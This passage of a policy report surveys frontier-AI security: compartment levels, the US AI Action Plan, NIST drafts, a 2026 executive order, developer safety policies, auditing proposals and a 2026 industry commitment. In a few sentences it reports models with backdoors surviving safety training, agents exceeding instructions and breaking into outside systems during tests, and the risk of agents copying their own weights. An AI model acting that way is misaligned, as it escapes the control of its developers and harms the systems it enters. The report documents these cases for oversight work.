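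At ISL3, the recipe belongs to a compartment with the codeword ALPINE, and Chen works in another, called SUMMIT. Staff sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment. Chen never sees the recipe. Instead, an ALPINE member gets the compartment owner's approval and writes a summary of how the results vary with the data, leaving out the techniques and settings. The system logs the transfer and raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything. An attacker who took over all of SUMMIT's computers would get the summary but not the recipe.

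At ISL5, the teams work in separate shielded facilities, and nobody may belong to both. Chen doesn't know who works on ALPINE, so the request goes through administrators who aren't allowed to see technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary together, and a security officer reviews it. Two people then carry it on a removable drive to a handover point, and staff wipe the drive afterward. Because no network connects the teams, a foreign state would have to recruit someone in each compartment or break into each building.

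The case is fictional, so it shows how the rules fit together but not how well they work. It also assumes that one question is enough to get a useful answer. Research usually takes many rounds, and at ISL5 every follow-up question would go through the whole procedure again. If each round took two days, ten rounds would take four working weeks. When the secret is one short idea, a skilled reader may also guess it from the summary's description of where it works best.

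Delays like these can set a developer back as much as a theft. If security rules slowed its research by a third, it would lose eight months of progress every two years. That would shrink its lead over an unrestricted rival by as much as the theft of a method that halves training costs. ISL5 therefore makes sense only for a few exceptional secrets, while ISL3 looks like a reasonable target for most unpublished methods.

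### What secrecy would cost science

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which ideas developers should keep secret, and say it is contested whether spreading general improvements in AI does more good than harm. But from ISL4 upward, the developer must review papers, blog posts and social media posts that might touch on sensitive work, and a cautious reviewer will often find it safest to refuse publication.

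If a company treated all its findings about threats as secrets, outside safety research would suffer and other developers would be exposed to attacks the company already knew about. The RAND report, for example, relies on published work to describe the threats, including Anthropic's finding that ordinary safety training failed to remove a backdoor from a model.

Sorting dangerous ideas from safe ones is difficult because many are both. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, made models much more useful and better at following instructions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a rival who had stolen it before publication would have gained an advantage in every later model. But publication gave every other developer and university a way to make models behave better.

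Under a standard, developers could publish weaknesses and safety failures by default, after allowing time for repairs, and temporarily withhold methods that mainly make models more capable. Others often discover the same methods independently, so permanent secrecy would restrict researchers long after it had stopped protecting anything.

Independent safety testers need more than publications, since they may have to examine an unreleased model or learn how the developer trained it. The SL5 draft's escort rule would let them into a red zone under supervision, and they could publish their conclusions after a check for secrets. The developer might also use that check to remove embarrassing findings, so someone outside the company should have to approve each cut. Employees who report safety problems need similar protection, because monitoring software can flag a whistleblower collecting evidence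 as a thief.

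## What the U.S. AI Action Plan asks for, what has been written since, and what is missing

A developer can secure its own buildings, but it needs the government to search intelligence files for an applicant's name, defend the airspace over a data center or repair the local water utility. The US government's broadest statement of what it intends to do is the *2025 AI Action Plan*, which the White House released on July 23, 2025. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* counts more than 90 policy goals in it, under the headings of innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

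Most of these goals aim for speed through fewer regulations, faster permits and more electricity. The security passages are short and scattered across all three parts. They are recommendations to federal agencies and do not require companies to do anything.

### Five requests to federal agencies

Five requests bear directly on the protection of frontier AI:

| Request | Who leads | Whom it mainly serves |
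|---|---|---|
| Write technical standards for high-security AI data centers | Defense Department, intelligence agencies, National Security Council and NIST, including its AI center, CAISI | Military and intelligence users |
| Keep adversary-made technology out of AI infrastructure | Nobody named | Data centers, power and telecommunications |
| Set up a center for sharing information about AI security threats | Department of Homeland Security, with CAISI and the National Cyber Director | Critical infrastructure sectors |
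| Add AI to incident response standards and playbooks | NIST, including CAISI, for the standards; nobody named for the playbooks | Response teams and federal agencies |
| Help developers protect their AI from hackers, insiders and other threats | Defense Department, Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and intelligence agencies | AI developers |

None of the five has a deadline, a budget or a way to check the result. The White House was firmer elsewhere in the Plan. To keep criminals from ordering dangerous DNA, it wants to require federally funded research institutions to use suppliers that screen orders and customers, and to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It could have attached similar conditions to the benefits it offers data center builders, such as federal land and quicker environmental permits. The only security condition in that part of the Plan concerns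 where equipment comes from.

The request for data center standards appears under a heading about data centers for the military and the intelligence agencies, and it covers only the places where those agencies' models "are deployed". The standards are meant to address attacks by the most capable states, similar to RAND's OC5 category. Commercial training clusters, where the weights are created, fall outside the request unless the agencies choose to include them. Securing a government site against a foreign state would do little good if a spy could copy the same weights from the developer's servers. Four bodies share the lead, so no single one is responsible for finishing the work.

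The rule on equipment is broad but vague. It calls for an AI computing stack "built on American products", with energy and telecommunications systems free of foreign adversaries' information and communications technology. Few AI servers would qualify if "American" means made in the United States, because most of NVIDIA's supply chain is in Asia, but parts could come from almost anywhere if it means sold by an American company. An agency would have to define the term before buyers could comply, and the Plan doesn't assign that job to any agency.

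The White House wanted an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Industries such as banking and electricity already have such centers, where companies warn one another about attacks. The AI center would share warnings "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors", which don't include AI. A hospital that uses AI would clearly benefit. It is less clear whether frontier developers would be members, although an early warning about a poisoned software package would be just as useful to them.

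The more practical request on incident response includes "fly-away kits", portable equipment that response teams take to a victim's site. It would also have federal security chiefs consult their agencies' AI officers when following CISA's playbooks for cyber incidents. A developer's own response team could borrow from the results, although the playbooks are for government.

Only the last request in the table is about the developers' own security. It is a single sentence and doesn't specify a standard, a program or anything else the agencies must produce.

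A security standard could also be used in the export deals the plan proposes. The White House wants American companies to sell allies complete packages of chips, models and software, in deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards", but it doesn't identify these standards. If the Commerce Department required a particular one, developers that want to build in the Gulf would have a strong commercial reason to meet it.

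### Gaps in current practice and gaps in the Plan

The White House acknowledged that engineers often can't explain a model's output, that poisoned data can corrupt AI systems, and that many operators of critical infrastructure have little money for defense. It also found that US export controls cover the main machines for making chips but leave out many of their components. By asking for new data center standards, it implied that the existing ones weren't good enough. The Foundation for American Innovation compared the existing standards and reached the same conclusion. Guo and Tomlinson wrote in NIST's July 2026 draft that established standards for AI data center security were still lacking.

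Some outside analysts focus instead on the problem that nobody is in charge. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, that proposes making CISA the lead agency for an AI sector. According to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026), the proposed sector would include the organizations that develop, train and run AI, along with data centers and specialized hardware. That is wider than the American Security Project's proposal, which covers only data centers and so would leave out a developer's research offices.

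The wider version fits the supply chain better, but it would be harder to run. SC Media notes that the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy and may not readily yield to CISA. Brackett warns that a very broad definition makes it hard to set priorities, and a sector that includes every organization making serious use of AI would have that problem. Regulators could limit the strictest expectations to the few companies that train frontier models.

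The Plan also omits other parts of the supply chain, most of them to do with people. It doesn't mention the offices from which engineers access the training cluster. It mentions insiders once, in the sentence about helping developers, and doesn't propose vetting staff. Yet the White House wants to train many more electricians and cooling technicians for AI infrastructure, and some of them will work within reach of the servers.

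The Plan aims to protect "intellectual property", which presumably includes algorithmic insights, but it proposes hardly any measures to secure them. The closest is a request for the Commerce and State departments to work with allies on protecting sensitive technology, including in universities. The Plan's measures on suppliers address their nationality, but not how carefully they build their products. IAPS has warned that attackers may compromise equipment from friendly countries too.

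The lack of graded levels may matter most in practice. The only level is "high-security", for sites that must withstand the strongest states. A developer that still struggles to keep out criminals and disgruntled employees has no intermediate target to work toward. OpenAI and Anthropic are in roughly that position if the December press reports about their security are correct.

The White House left the detailed controls to the agencies, which is reasonable for a national strategy, so the agencies' work since July 2025 is a better test than the plan itself.

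### The center with three names

CAISI has a part in four of the five requests. According to a House Science Committee hearing document (2026), it began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in 2023. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He made it industry's main government contact for AI testing and research, and asked it to evaluate the abilities and national security risks of American and foreign models.

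The center's latest name change followed an order of September 29, 2026, in which President Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By October the center was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Earlier documents, including the July draft on data centers, use the old name.

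The center's leadership may also be changing. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that three senior officials will move from the center to the White House, where they would answer to the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy and to the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Being closer to the president's staff could help the center get other agencies to act, but it could also draw senior people further into model testing and away from slower work on buildings and suppliers.

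### What NIST has drafted for data centers

NIST's most direct response to the Action Plan is SP 800-239, a threat analysis of AI data centers by Guo and Tomlinson. The first draft came out on July 27, 2026, just over a year after the Plan, and was open for comment until September 25. The document lays the groundwork for security guidelines that NIST has not yet written, so even a final version would not give developers controls to comply with.

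Guo and Tomlinson's draft cites the Plan's call for standards but covers data centers that train and run AI models in general, not only those for military or intelligence use. NIST's guidelines don't apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems agree. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies may adopt the draft's guidance or write their own rules, which could be classified. As a result, a request that began with military sites has produced a public document that is more useful to commercial developers, who can use it voluntarily.

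Developers also had a chance to influence it. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* advised companies to comment so that the final text would allow "adequate flexibility" in their duties. The advice makes sense for a law firm's clients, who know which controls would stop a cluster from working. But a text that is too flexible would cause assessors the same trouble as a blank that each developer fills in for itself.

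NIST also asked for notice of any patents a company would have to use to comply, and for assurances that the owners would license them free or on reasonable terms. This could matter if later guidelines require particular forms of hardware isolation, because a developer with only one possible supplier would have little power to negotiate the price.

Guo and Tomlinson give no date for the "correlative initiative" that will cover the site, its power and cooling controls, its suppliers and its staff. These parts take the longest to change, so a developer that starts construction in 2027 may have to design its building before NIST's guidance exists.

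### The July 2026 workshop

At an online workshop on July 22 and 23, 2026, NIST gave an idea of what that initiative might contain. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026) describes the workshop as part of the agency's effort to develop standards for secure AI data centers, and lists construction, operational technology, supply chains and personnel among the topics. A Pentagon supercomputing program helped organize the workshop.

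The agenda from NIST (2026) includes four talks about documents that could eventually fit together:

| Speaker | Subject | What it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Bennett Tomlinson, CAISI | A framework for AI data center security standards | A structure for the whole site |
| Jair Aguirre, RAND | An SL3 standard | Protection against criminals and insiders |
| Lisa Thiergart, SL5 Task Force | The SL5 overlay | Protection against the most capable states |
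| Luis Cosio, SL5 | "AI705", an overlay on ICD 705 | Secure work areas and protection against leaking signals |

RAND's SL3 standard may be the most useful of these in the near term. RAND's 2024 lists of measures were only a starting point. A full standard would let an outside assessor determine whether a company meets SL3, which journalists now have to establish through anonymous sources. It would also suit many more companies than SL5, including cloud providers and smaller developers that could not afford an air-gapped campus.

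AI705 takes up the SL5 draft's suggestion of a separate overlay for AI sites. Its title refers to work areas as well as data centers, so it might address staff offices, which the Action Plan leaves out. Its most useful contribution would be separate rules for offices where nobody can access the weights.

No talk on the agenda has SL4 in its title. That level is meant to protect against routine operations by state agencies, which are far more common than top-priority ones. With standards only for SL3 and SL5, a developer that had reached SL3 would next have to move to an isolated network and vet its whole workforce again. Many would probably stop at SL3. An SL4 standard could specify which parts of SL5 to build first, such as hardware limits on outgoing data.

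The list of speakers is a reason for some caution because it includes nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or NVIDIA, though Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Qualcomm and CrowdStrike are on it. Staff from the missing companies may have attended without speaking, and engineers from frontier developers belong to the SL5 Task Force. Still, NIST will need detailed objections from the companies that run the largest clusters and make most of the accelerators. Their comments on a draft would help NIST find unworkable controls before developers quietly ignore them.

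### Standards for AI in general

NIST is also writing the Cyber AI Profile, security guidance for everyone who builds or uses AI. It adapts the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's general list of security outcomes. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft gives AI-specific considerations for every item in the framework, from detecting intruders to securing suppliers, and that more than 6,500 people joined the community NIST consulted. NIST took comments on this preliminary draft until January 30, 2026.

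A profile helps managers decide what to work on first but contains few specific requirements. NIST plans to supply these requirements in its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), which National Law Review describes as implementation-level guidance to go with the profile. Like the SL5 draft, the overlays build on SP 800-53.

However, they assume a much more ordinary organization than a frontier AI developer. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) starts from the moderate baseline, and one of its examples is a company that uses AI to predict when its equipment will need repair. Someone might tamper with that model to cause a breakdown, but a foreign state is unlikely to spend $1 billion to steal it. NIST's original proposal for the series also included an overlay for AI developers. That overlay would be far more relevant to frontier training if it started from the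 high baseline and covered checkpoints.

Two other bodies finished their documents sooner. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025, with 243 control objectives in 18 areas. The matrix marks which party, such as the cloud provider, the model's developer or the customer, is responsible for each control. These assignments would be useful at a site with split ownership, such as Abilene.

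ETSI, a European standards organization, published a specification of basic security requirements for AI in April 2025 and later turned it into a European Standard. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to retirement, including the disposal of old models and data. A frontier developer could use either document to check for omissions in its own security. But both have to suit thousands of ordinary organizations, and a developer could satisfy them with security far weaker than RAND recommends for defending against a state.

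The guidance on power and cooling is more specialized. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026) announced a new draft of SP 800-82 in September, with comments due November 30. The revision adds building automation and water systems to its introduction to the field and gives more advice on protecting the systems that manage industrial equipment. The attacks on American utilities exposed these weak points. The draft isn't specific to AI, so a developer would have to add its own limits, such as how long a hall of liquid-cooled racks can go without pumps.

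Guidance on incident response has progressed fastest. In October, NIST's CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for developers. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and include restricting any channel through which an AI agent could copy model weights.

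The advice from NIST, NSA and CISA, though, covers agents that exceed their instructions during training or testing, as happened in the break-in at Hugging Face. It excludes actions that an outside attacker caused, for instance by planting a backdoor in the model. Developers can apply the general advice on keeping evidence and shutting systems down to an ordinary theft, but they still lack a common procedure for responding to stolen weights or a poisoned training run. Nobody can revoke a copied model, so such a procedure would have to focus mainly on finding how the attacker got in, protecting the next model and warning the government.

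### The June 2026 order and the testing framework

The most prominent federal action since the Plan is the White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. President Trump had been due to sign an earlier draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand. The Washington lobbying firm BGR writes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that he reportedly did so after objections from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and calls the signed order a scaled-back version.

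Unlike the Action Plan, the order has deadlines. It gave several agencies 30 days to start strengthening the government's own computer systems. In the same period, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA were to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators could cooperate on finding and repairing software flaws. Within 60 days, or by August 1, the agencies had to design a testing framework for frontier models, which works roughly as follows:

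1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and decide how capable it must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
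4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to improve their defenses early.

Participation is voluntary, and the White House ruled out using this part of the order to create a licensing system. By October, Reuters was reporting that CAISSI had a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment.

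Law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) accurately describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. Little of the order concerns the security of the developers themselves. The tests measure what a model could do to other people's computers, so they wouldn't reveal that its weights were stored on a server that a criminal group could break into.

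One of the order's stated aims is to protect American intellectual property from theft, but few of its actions do this directly. The clearinghouse should help, because developers run much of the same flawed software as everyone else. The attorney general must also prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which may deter criminals but probably not a foreign intelligence service. The order's only explicit safeguards for models cover confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, and they apply to the access a developer gives the government, not to the developer's own network. These safeguards are sensible, since every agency that handles an unreleased model is another target.

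A presidential memorandum from the same month comes closer to protecting developers, because it allows for partnerships that could include help with vetting their staff. Most of CAISSI's visible work still concerns models. Its newest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which NIST released for comment on November 24, is also about evaluation.

Testing could nevertheless supply an independent threshold, which security standards lack. The SL5 draft lets each developer set the threshold above which a model needs the strictest protection, so a company in a hurry could set it too high. The NSA has no product to launch, so a voluntary standard could rely on its findings and require, say, at least SL3 for any model it finds to be a "covered frontier model."

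The trigger would be incomplete because it depends on skill in cyberattacks, so it could miss a model whose main danger is that it can speed up AI research or help design a biological weapon. The tests are classified, so outsiders cannot check how the threshold was set. And a developer may ask for a finding only late in training, after it has saved many checkpoints. The developer would have to protect a model from the start if it had good reason to expect the model to cross the threshold.

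### Coverage of the supply chain

The table lists finished standards or guidance for only five of the ten links, and most of these were not written for frontier AI. "AI705" and RAND's SL3 standard are listed below as workshop subjects because a talk is weaker evidence of progress than a published text.

| Link | What the Plan asks | Main documents | Status | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
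| Chip factories | More chip production in the United States | SP 800-161 on supply chain risk; accelerator controls in the SL5 draft | Finished but general; version 0.1 | A shared set of security requirements that large buyers insist on |
| Servers and firmware | American products, with no adversary-made technology | SP 800-193 on firmware; SP 800-161 | Finished but general | Controls for the BMC, and checks for tampering in equipment from friendly countries |
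| Data center building | Standards for military and intelligence sites | ICD 705; SL5 draft; AI705 | Finished, for secret rooms; version 0.1; workshop talk in July 2026 | A decision on which rules a commercial AI site needs |
| Power and cooling | A larger, more reliable grid without adversary-made technology | SP 800-82, revision 4 | Draft; comments closed November 30, 2026 | Limits for liquid-cooled AI halls, and security duties shared with utilities |
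| Computing and network | The same standards for military and intelligence sites | SP 800-239; CAISI framework; RAND's SL3 standard; SL5 draft | Draft, with comments closed September 25, 2026; two workshop talks in July 2026; version 0.1 | Testable controls for each level, especially SL4 |
| Software and training data | Sharing of known AI vulnerabilities | Cyber AI Profile; COSAiS; Cloud Security Alliance matrix; ETSI standard | Preliminary draft; outline for predictive AI; the last two published | Reliable detection of poisoned data, and an agreed list of an AI system's components |
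| Staff | Help for developers against insider threats | Vetting levels in the SL5 draft | Version 0.1 | A lawful way to use government checks for private staff |
| Offices and know-how | Protection of intellectual property | RAND's insight security levels; AI705 | Research report from July 2026; workshop talk in July 2026 | A standard for research offices where nobody can reach the weights |
| Public service | Evaluation of frontier models for national security risks | Testing framework under the June 2026 order; SP 800-239 | Voluntary framework; draft | Requirements for detecting and limiting distillation |
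| Response to incidents | AI in response standards and playbooks | Key practices from CAISSI, the NSA and CISA | Version 1.0, October 2026 | A procedure for stolen weights and sabotaged training runs |

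## How voluntary standards are adopted and checked

With much of the supply chain lacking a finished standard, the leading developers mostly follow security policies they wrote themselves. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish them, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the only twelve policies METR found in December 2025, so at least eight of those 20 companies had not published one.

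### What five developers promise

In most of these policies, the developer names an ability that would make a model dangerous, tests its models for that ability, and promises stronger protection once a model has it. Of the twelve policies, only the one from the South Korean company Naver does not cover protecting model weights. Nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and eight specify when the company would stop developing a model.

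The table shows five policies as they stood in December 2025:

| Developer and policy | Attacker or level it names | What triggers the protection | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies, but not states that single the company out or sophisticated insiders | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Company officers and the board; an outside reviewer about once a year, for procedures only |
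| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | None; it lists types of control | A "High" ability, such as helping a novice create a known biological threat | An internal Safety Advisory Group; outside auditors for security controls |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | RAND's SL2 to SL4, as recommendations | A "critical capability level", for instance in weapons, hacking or AI research | Internal councils |
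| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | None | A "high" or "critical" rating for how far the model would help someone cause a catastrophe | Senior managers |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | A motivated attacker who is not a state | None; the promise is general | "Risk owners" inside the company |

The three companies' capability thresholds are more alike than the protections they attach to them. Anthropic and OpenAI both set a threshold at the point where a model can help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon. Past that threshold, Anthropic promises to keep out crime syndicates, while OpenAI promises a list of controls without saying which attackers they should stop. Google DeepMind recommends SL2 for its first weapons threshold, which RAND designed to stop professionals working alone. A customer can't tell from the three policies which company would protect the same model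 best.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels, which at least gives outsiders something to measure. The company recommends SL3 for a model that greatly speeds up AI research and SL4 for one that could automate it. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the SL5 draft for almost the same situation as the second, so the two documents differ by a full level on nearly the same danger, even though they use the same scale.

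The other policies are harder to test. A lone hacker and a syndicate with a million dollars are both "motivated" attackers, but stopping them takes very different defenses. Meta promises to prevent theft of its most dangerous models as far as is technically feasible and commercially practical, but only Meta knows what it considers practical. In METR's comparison, xAI is also the only one of the five without a condition for halting development, which matters for security because a model is worth stealing months before anyone decides whether to release it.

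Company employees do most of the checking. The yearly outside review in Anthropic's policy covers whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether a thief could get in. Each company can also rewrite the commitments it is checking. In May 2025, about a week before Anthropic first applied its stronger protections to a model, it narrowed them to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic may have been honestly correcting a promise it couldn't keep, but customers who had relied on the earlier wording had no say.

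### How companies kept their 2023 commitments

The best evidence so far of what happens after companies sign voluntary commitments comes from the eight that the White House obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023. Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worded exactly as in the commitments. They then searched 16 companies' own publications up to the end of 2024, partly with an AI search tool, and ignored leaks and press reports. A company earned a point for each indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

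The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of 30 points, and Apple last with 13 percent, or four points. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group. Joining the forum may have encouraged them to keep their promises, but they are also large or specialized AI companies with plenty of staff to write policy documents, so the pattern doesn't show that membership raised their scores.

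The 16 companies scored unusually low on weight security, averaging 17 percent. It had three indicators: cybersecurity practices for weights, a program for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Eleven companies, including Meta and NVIDIA, scored zero on all three. The other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, earned all of the roughly eight points awarded, out of a possible 48.

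These scores measure what companies disclosed. A company that scored zero may have had no insider threat program, or it may have had a good one and kept it secret to avoid helping spies. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish anything. They still consider disclosure a fair test of such public promises, and think companies could reveal more without weakening their security. For example, a developer could publish the date of its last penetration test by an outside firm without describing any flaws the test found.

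Some scores of zero were also unfair because the White House gave the same text to companies with very different businesses, including some that largely don't develop models and so had few weights to guard. The first version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company with weaker models could argue that it hadn't promised anything yet.

A high score could be just as misleading, because a document can describe a control that the company has not finished installing, such as the setting that was missing from OpenAI's two infected devices.

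Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments more than the companies. The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments and did not require reporting on them. They recommend that next time a government specify exactly what evidence would count as success, write different commitments for different parts of the supply chain, and require a public report, for instance after six months.

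Newer ratings come from the December 2026 press reports on OpenAI and Anthropic. These ratings cover the companies' defenses rather than their publications, so they are more relevant to a customer, but outsiders can't check how the assessors reached them.

### Four ways to back up a standard

In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven US systems for making companies follow security standards, including ones in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. They also interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. The bodies that set up the seven systems had all concluded that market forces alone would not produce enough security.

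They found that every such system needs four elements. Someone must have the authority, money and expertise to run it. Security requirements must specify what companies have to protect and how well. Someone must verify compliance through audits, inspections or mandatory reports. And there must be enforcement, so that a company that fails to comply loses something, such as money or a permission it already had. Where one of these elements was weak, fewer companies complied and more gaps remained.

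RAND's researchers also recommend that requirements be proportionate to each company's risk and resources, and that companies have a say in writing them. They then describe four models for frontier AI. The last column gives their ratings, with the third rating turned round so that "high" means a heavy burden:

| Model | Who would run it | How it checks companies | What a company risks | Security / compliance / burden |
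|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standard | A new institute in the Commerce Department, which Congress would have to create | Inspections, quarterly risk reports, break-in tests by the government | Rising penalties, up to suspension of its operations | High / high / high |
| Authorization for federal use | The General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency | An outside assessor, regular scans for flaws | Its authorization to sell to agencies | Medium / medium / medium |
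| Industry-led certification | A consortium with committees for standards, disputes and compliance | An outside assessor, regular scans for flaws | Its certificate, and public notice of the failure | Medium-low / medium-low / low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each company | No common check | Only what the market imposes | Low / low / low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgments, since nobody has tried the first three models on frontier developers. The order is still plausible, because a government regulator can reach every high-risk developer, while federal purchasing rules reach only those that want to sell to agencies. Some companies would stop selling to the government if those rules were very strict.

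Industry certification is the closest of the four to an ordinary voluntary standard. A developer would register its model, assess itself, and hire an outside auditor. A committee would review the audit and list the company in a public register, and monitoring would continue afterward. Joining is voluntary, but members have to accept the rules. The weakness is that a company risks little except its reputation by staying out, so the consortium might soften its requirements to attract members. However, engineers who helped write a rule know whether it works on a training cluster and may take it more seriously.

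Self-regulation rates lowest, but Mitch and colleagues add several kinds of government help to it, including shared intelligence, break-in testing and staff vetting. No consortium could supply any of these. A developer aiming for SL4 or SL5 would need them under every model, so self-regulation with government help makes little sense as an alternative to the other three models.

RAND does not recommend a single model and says the choice depends on how dangerous policymakers think frontier AI may become. It rates only the government-enforced model as protecting against hostile states, which suggests that a purely private certificate is more realistic for SL3, the level meant to protect against criminals and insiders, than for SL5.

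### Auditing a frontier developer

Three of RAND's models depend on skilled people examining a developer's private systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out how they might do this. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous checking by outsiders who have deep but secure access to information the company doesn't publish. An auditor would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

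The proposed audits would cover four kinds of risk: information security, misuse, unintended behavior by the AI, and social harms such as addiction. Auditors would examine the whole company as well as each model, because a system can cause harm without ever reaching the public, for example if an unreleased model's weights are stolen.

The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify, on a scale of AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

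- **AAL-1** matches the best of what outside assessors do today. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly speak about one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** requires more private information, less trust in the company's statements and a broader look at the whole organization. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
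- **AAL-3** takes still fewer of the company's assumptions for granted. Auditors don't yet have the technical tools or the organization to carry it out.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out any significant deception by the company. It too is beyond current methods.

These assurance levels describe how sure the auditor is, unlike RAND's SL1 to SL5, which describe how good the defenses are. A thorough AAL-2 audit could therefore establish beyond reasonable doubt that a developer's security is poor. A useful certificate would have to state both levels, for example "meets SL3, checked at AAL-2".

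Audit results also go out of date. Under the proposal, each finding would list the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they change. A January finding about one enclave that stores model weights means little if the developer copies the weights to a second data center in March. Matters that change slowly, such as how managers make safety decisions, would get a periodic in-depth review. A new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra one, and software would monitor settings that change every day.

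*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that giving auditors access to code, logs and infrastructure produces better audits but increases the security risk. An auditor's notes on a developer's weaknesses would help an attacker, and the break-in at Mercor has shown that attackers target the companies that serve AI developers. Employing auditors in-house keeps the information inside the company but makes the auditors less independent. A team of staff and outside auditors is a compromise.

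Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to a few auditors, on the company's premises and under strict confidentiality agreements. In some cases an AI system could analyze material too sensitive for any outsider to see and report only the result. The SL5 draft's escort rule would let the developer see everything the auditors looked at, which helps security but makes surprise checks difficult.

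Auditors' independence is also at risk because the company normally pays its auditor and can hire a more lenient one the next year. The proposal calls for auditors to disclose their financial ties, for a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and its auditor, and for research on other ways to pay auditors. It also recommends creating a body to audit the auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit US public companies and can penalize them for bad work.

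Several people who wrote the proposal work for organizations that already test AI models or could sell audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They stand to gain from demand for audits, but they also know how hard it is to get information from a developer. The more serious practical limit is that two of the four levels don't exist yet. At the two that do, a company determined to hide a weakness from its auditor might well succeed.

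Brundage and colleagues propose using insurance and government purchasing to get companies to take part. They want governments to tell insurers quickly whether ordinary policies may exclude AI risks, and to require frontier developers that sell to governments to carry insurance that explicitly covers those risks. An insurer that might have to pay for a theft would want to see the developer's audit before issuing a policy.

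### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

In September 2026, the largest developers accepted outside auditing in principle. After a meeting with President Trump on September 29, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed a short four-point document. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

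The signers agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
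3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. According to the text, lawmakers may eventually turn the measures into law.

The first layer reflects the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into systems outside their tests, and it covers what a model might do to others. Neither Duball nor Mascellino mentions any term on weight theft, building security, staff vetting or supplier trustworthiness. Signing therefore doesn't commit NVIDIA to making its chips more secure, even though it makes most of the other signers' hardware.

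Judged by RAND's four elements, the pact is strongest on verification, which the 2023 commitments lacked, and much weaker on requirements. An auditor can find that a company's controls work as intended, but Mascellino's account mentions no standard for deciding whether those controls are sufficient. Wang and colleagues want promises that outsiders can verify, and the pact would do little to meet that demand because the auditor's reports go to the board committee and not to the public.

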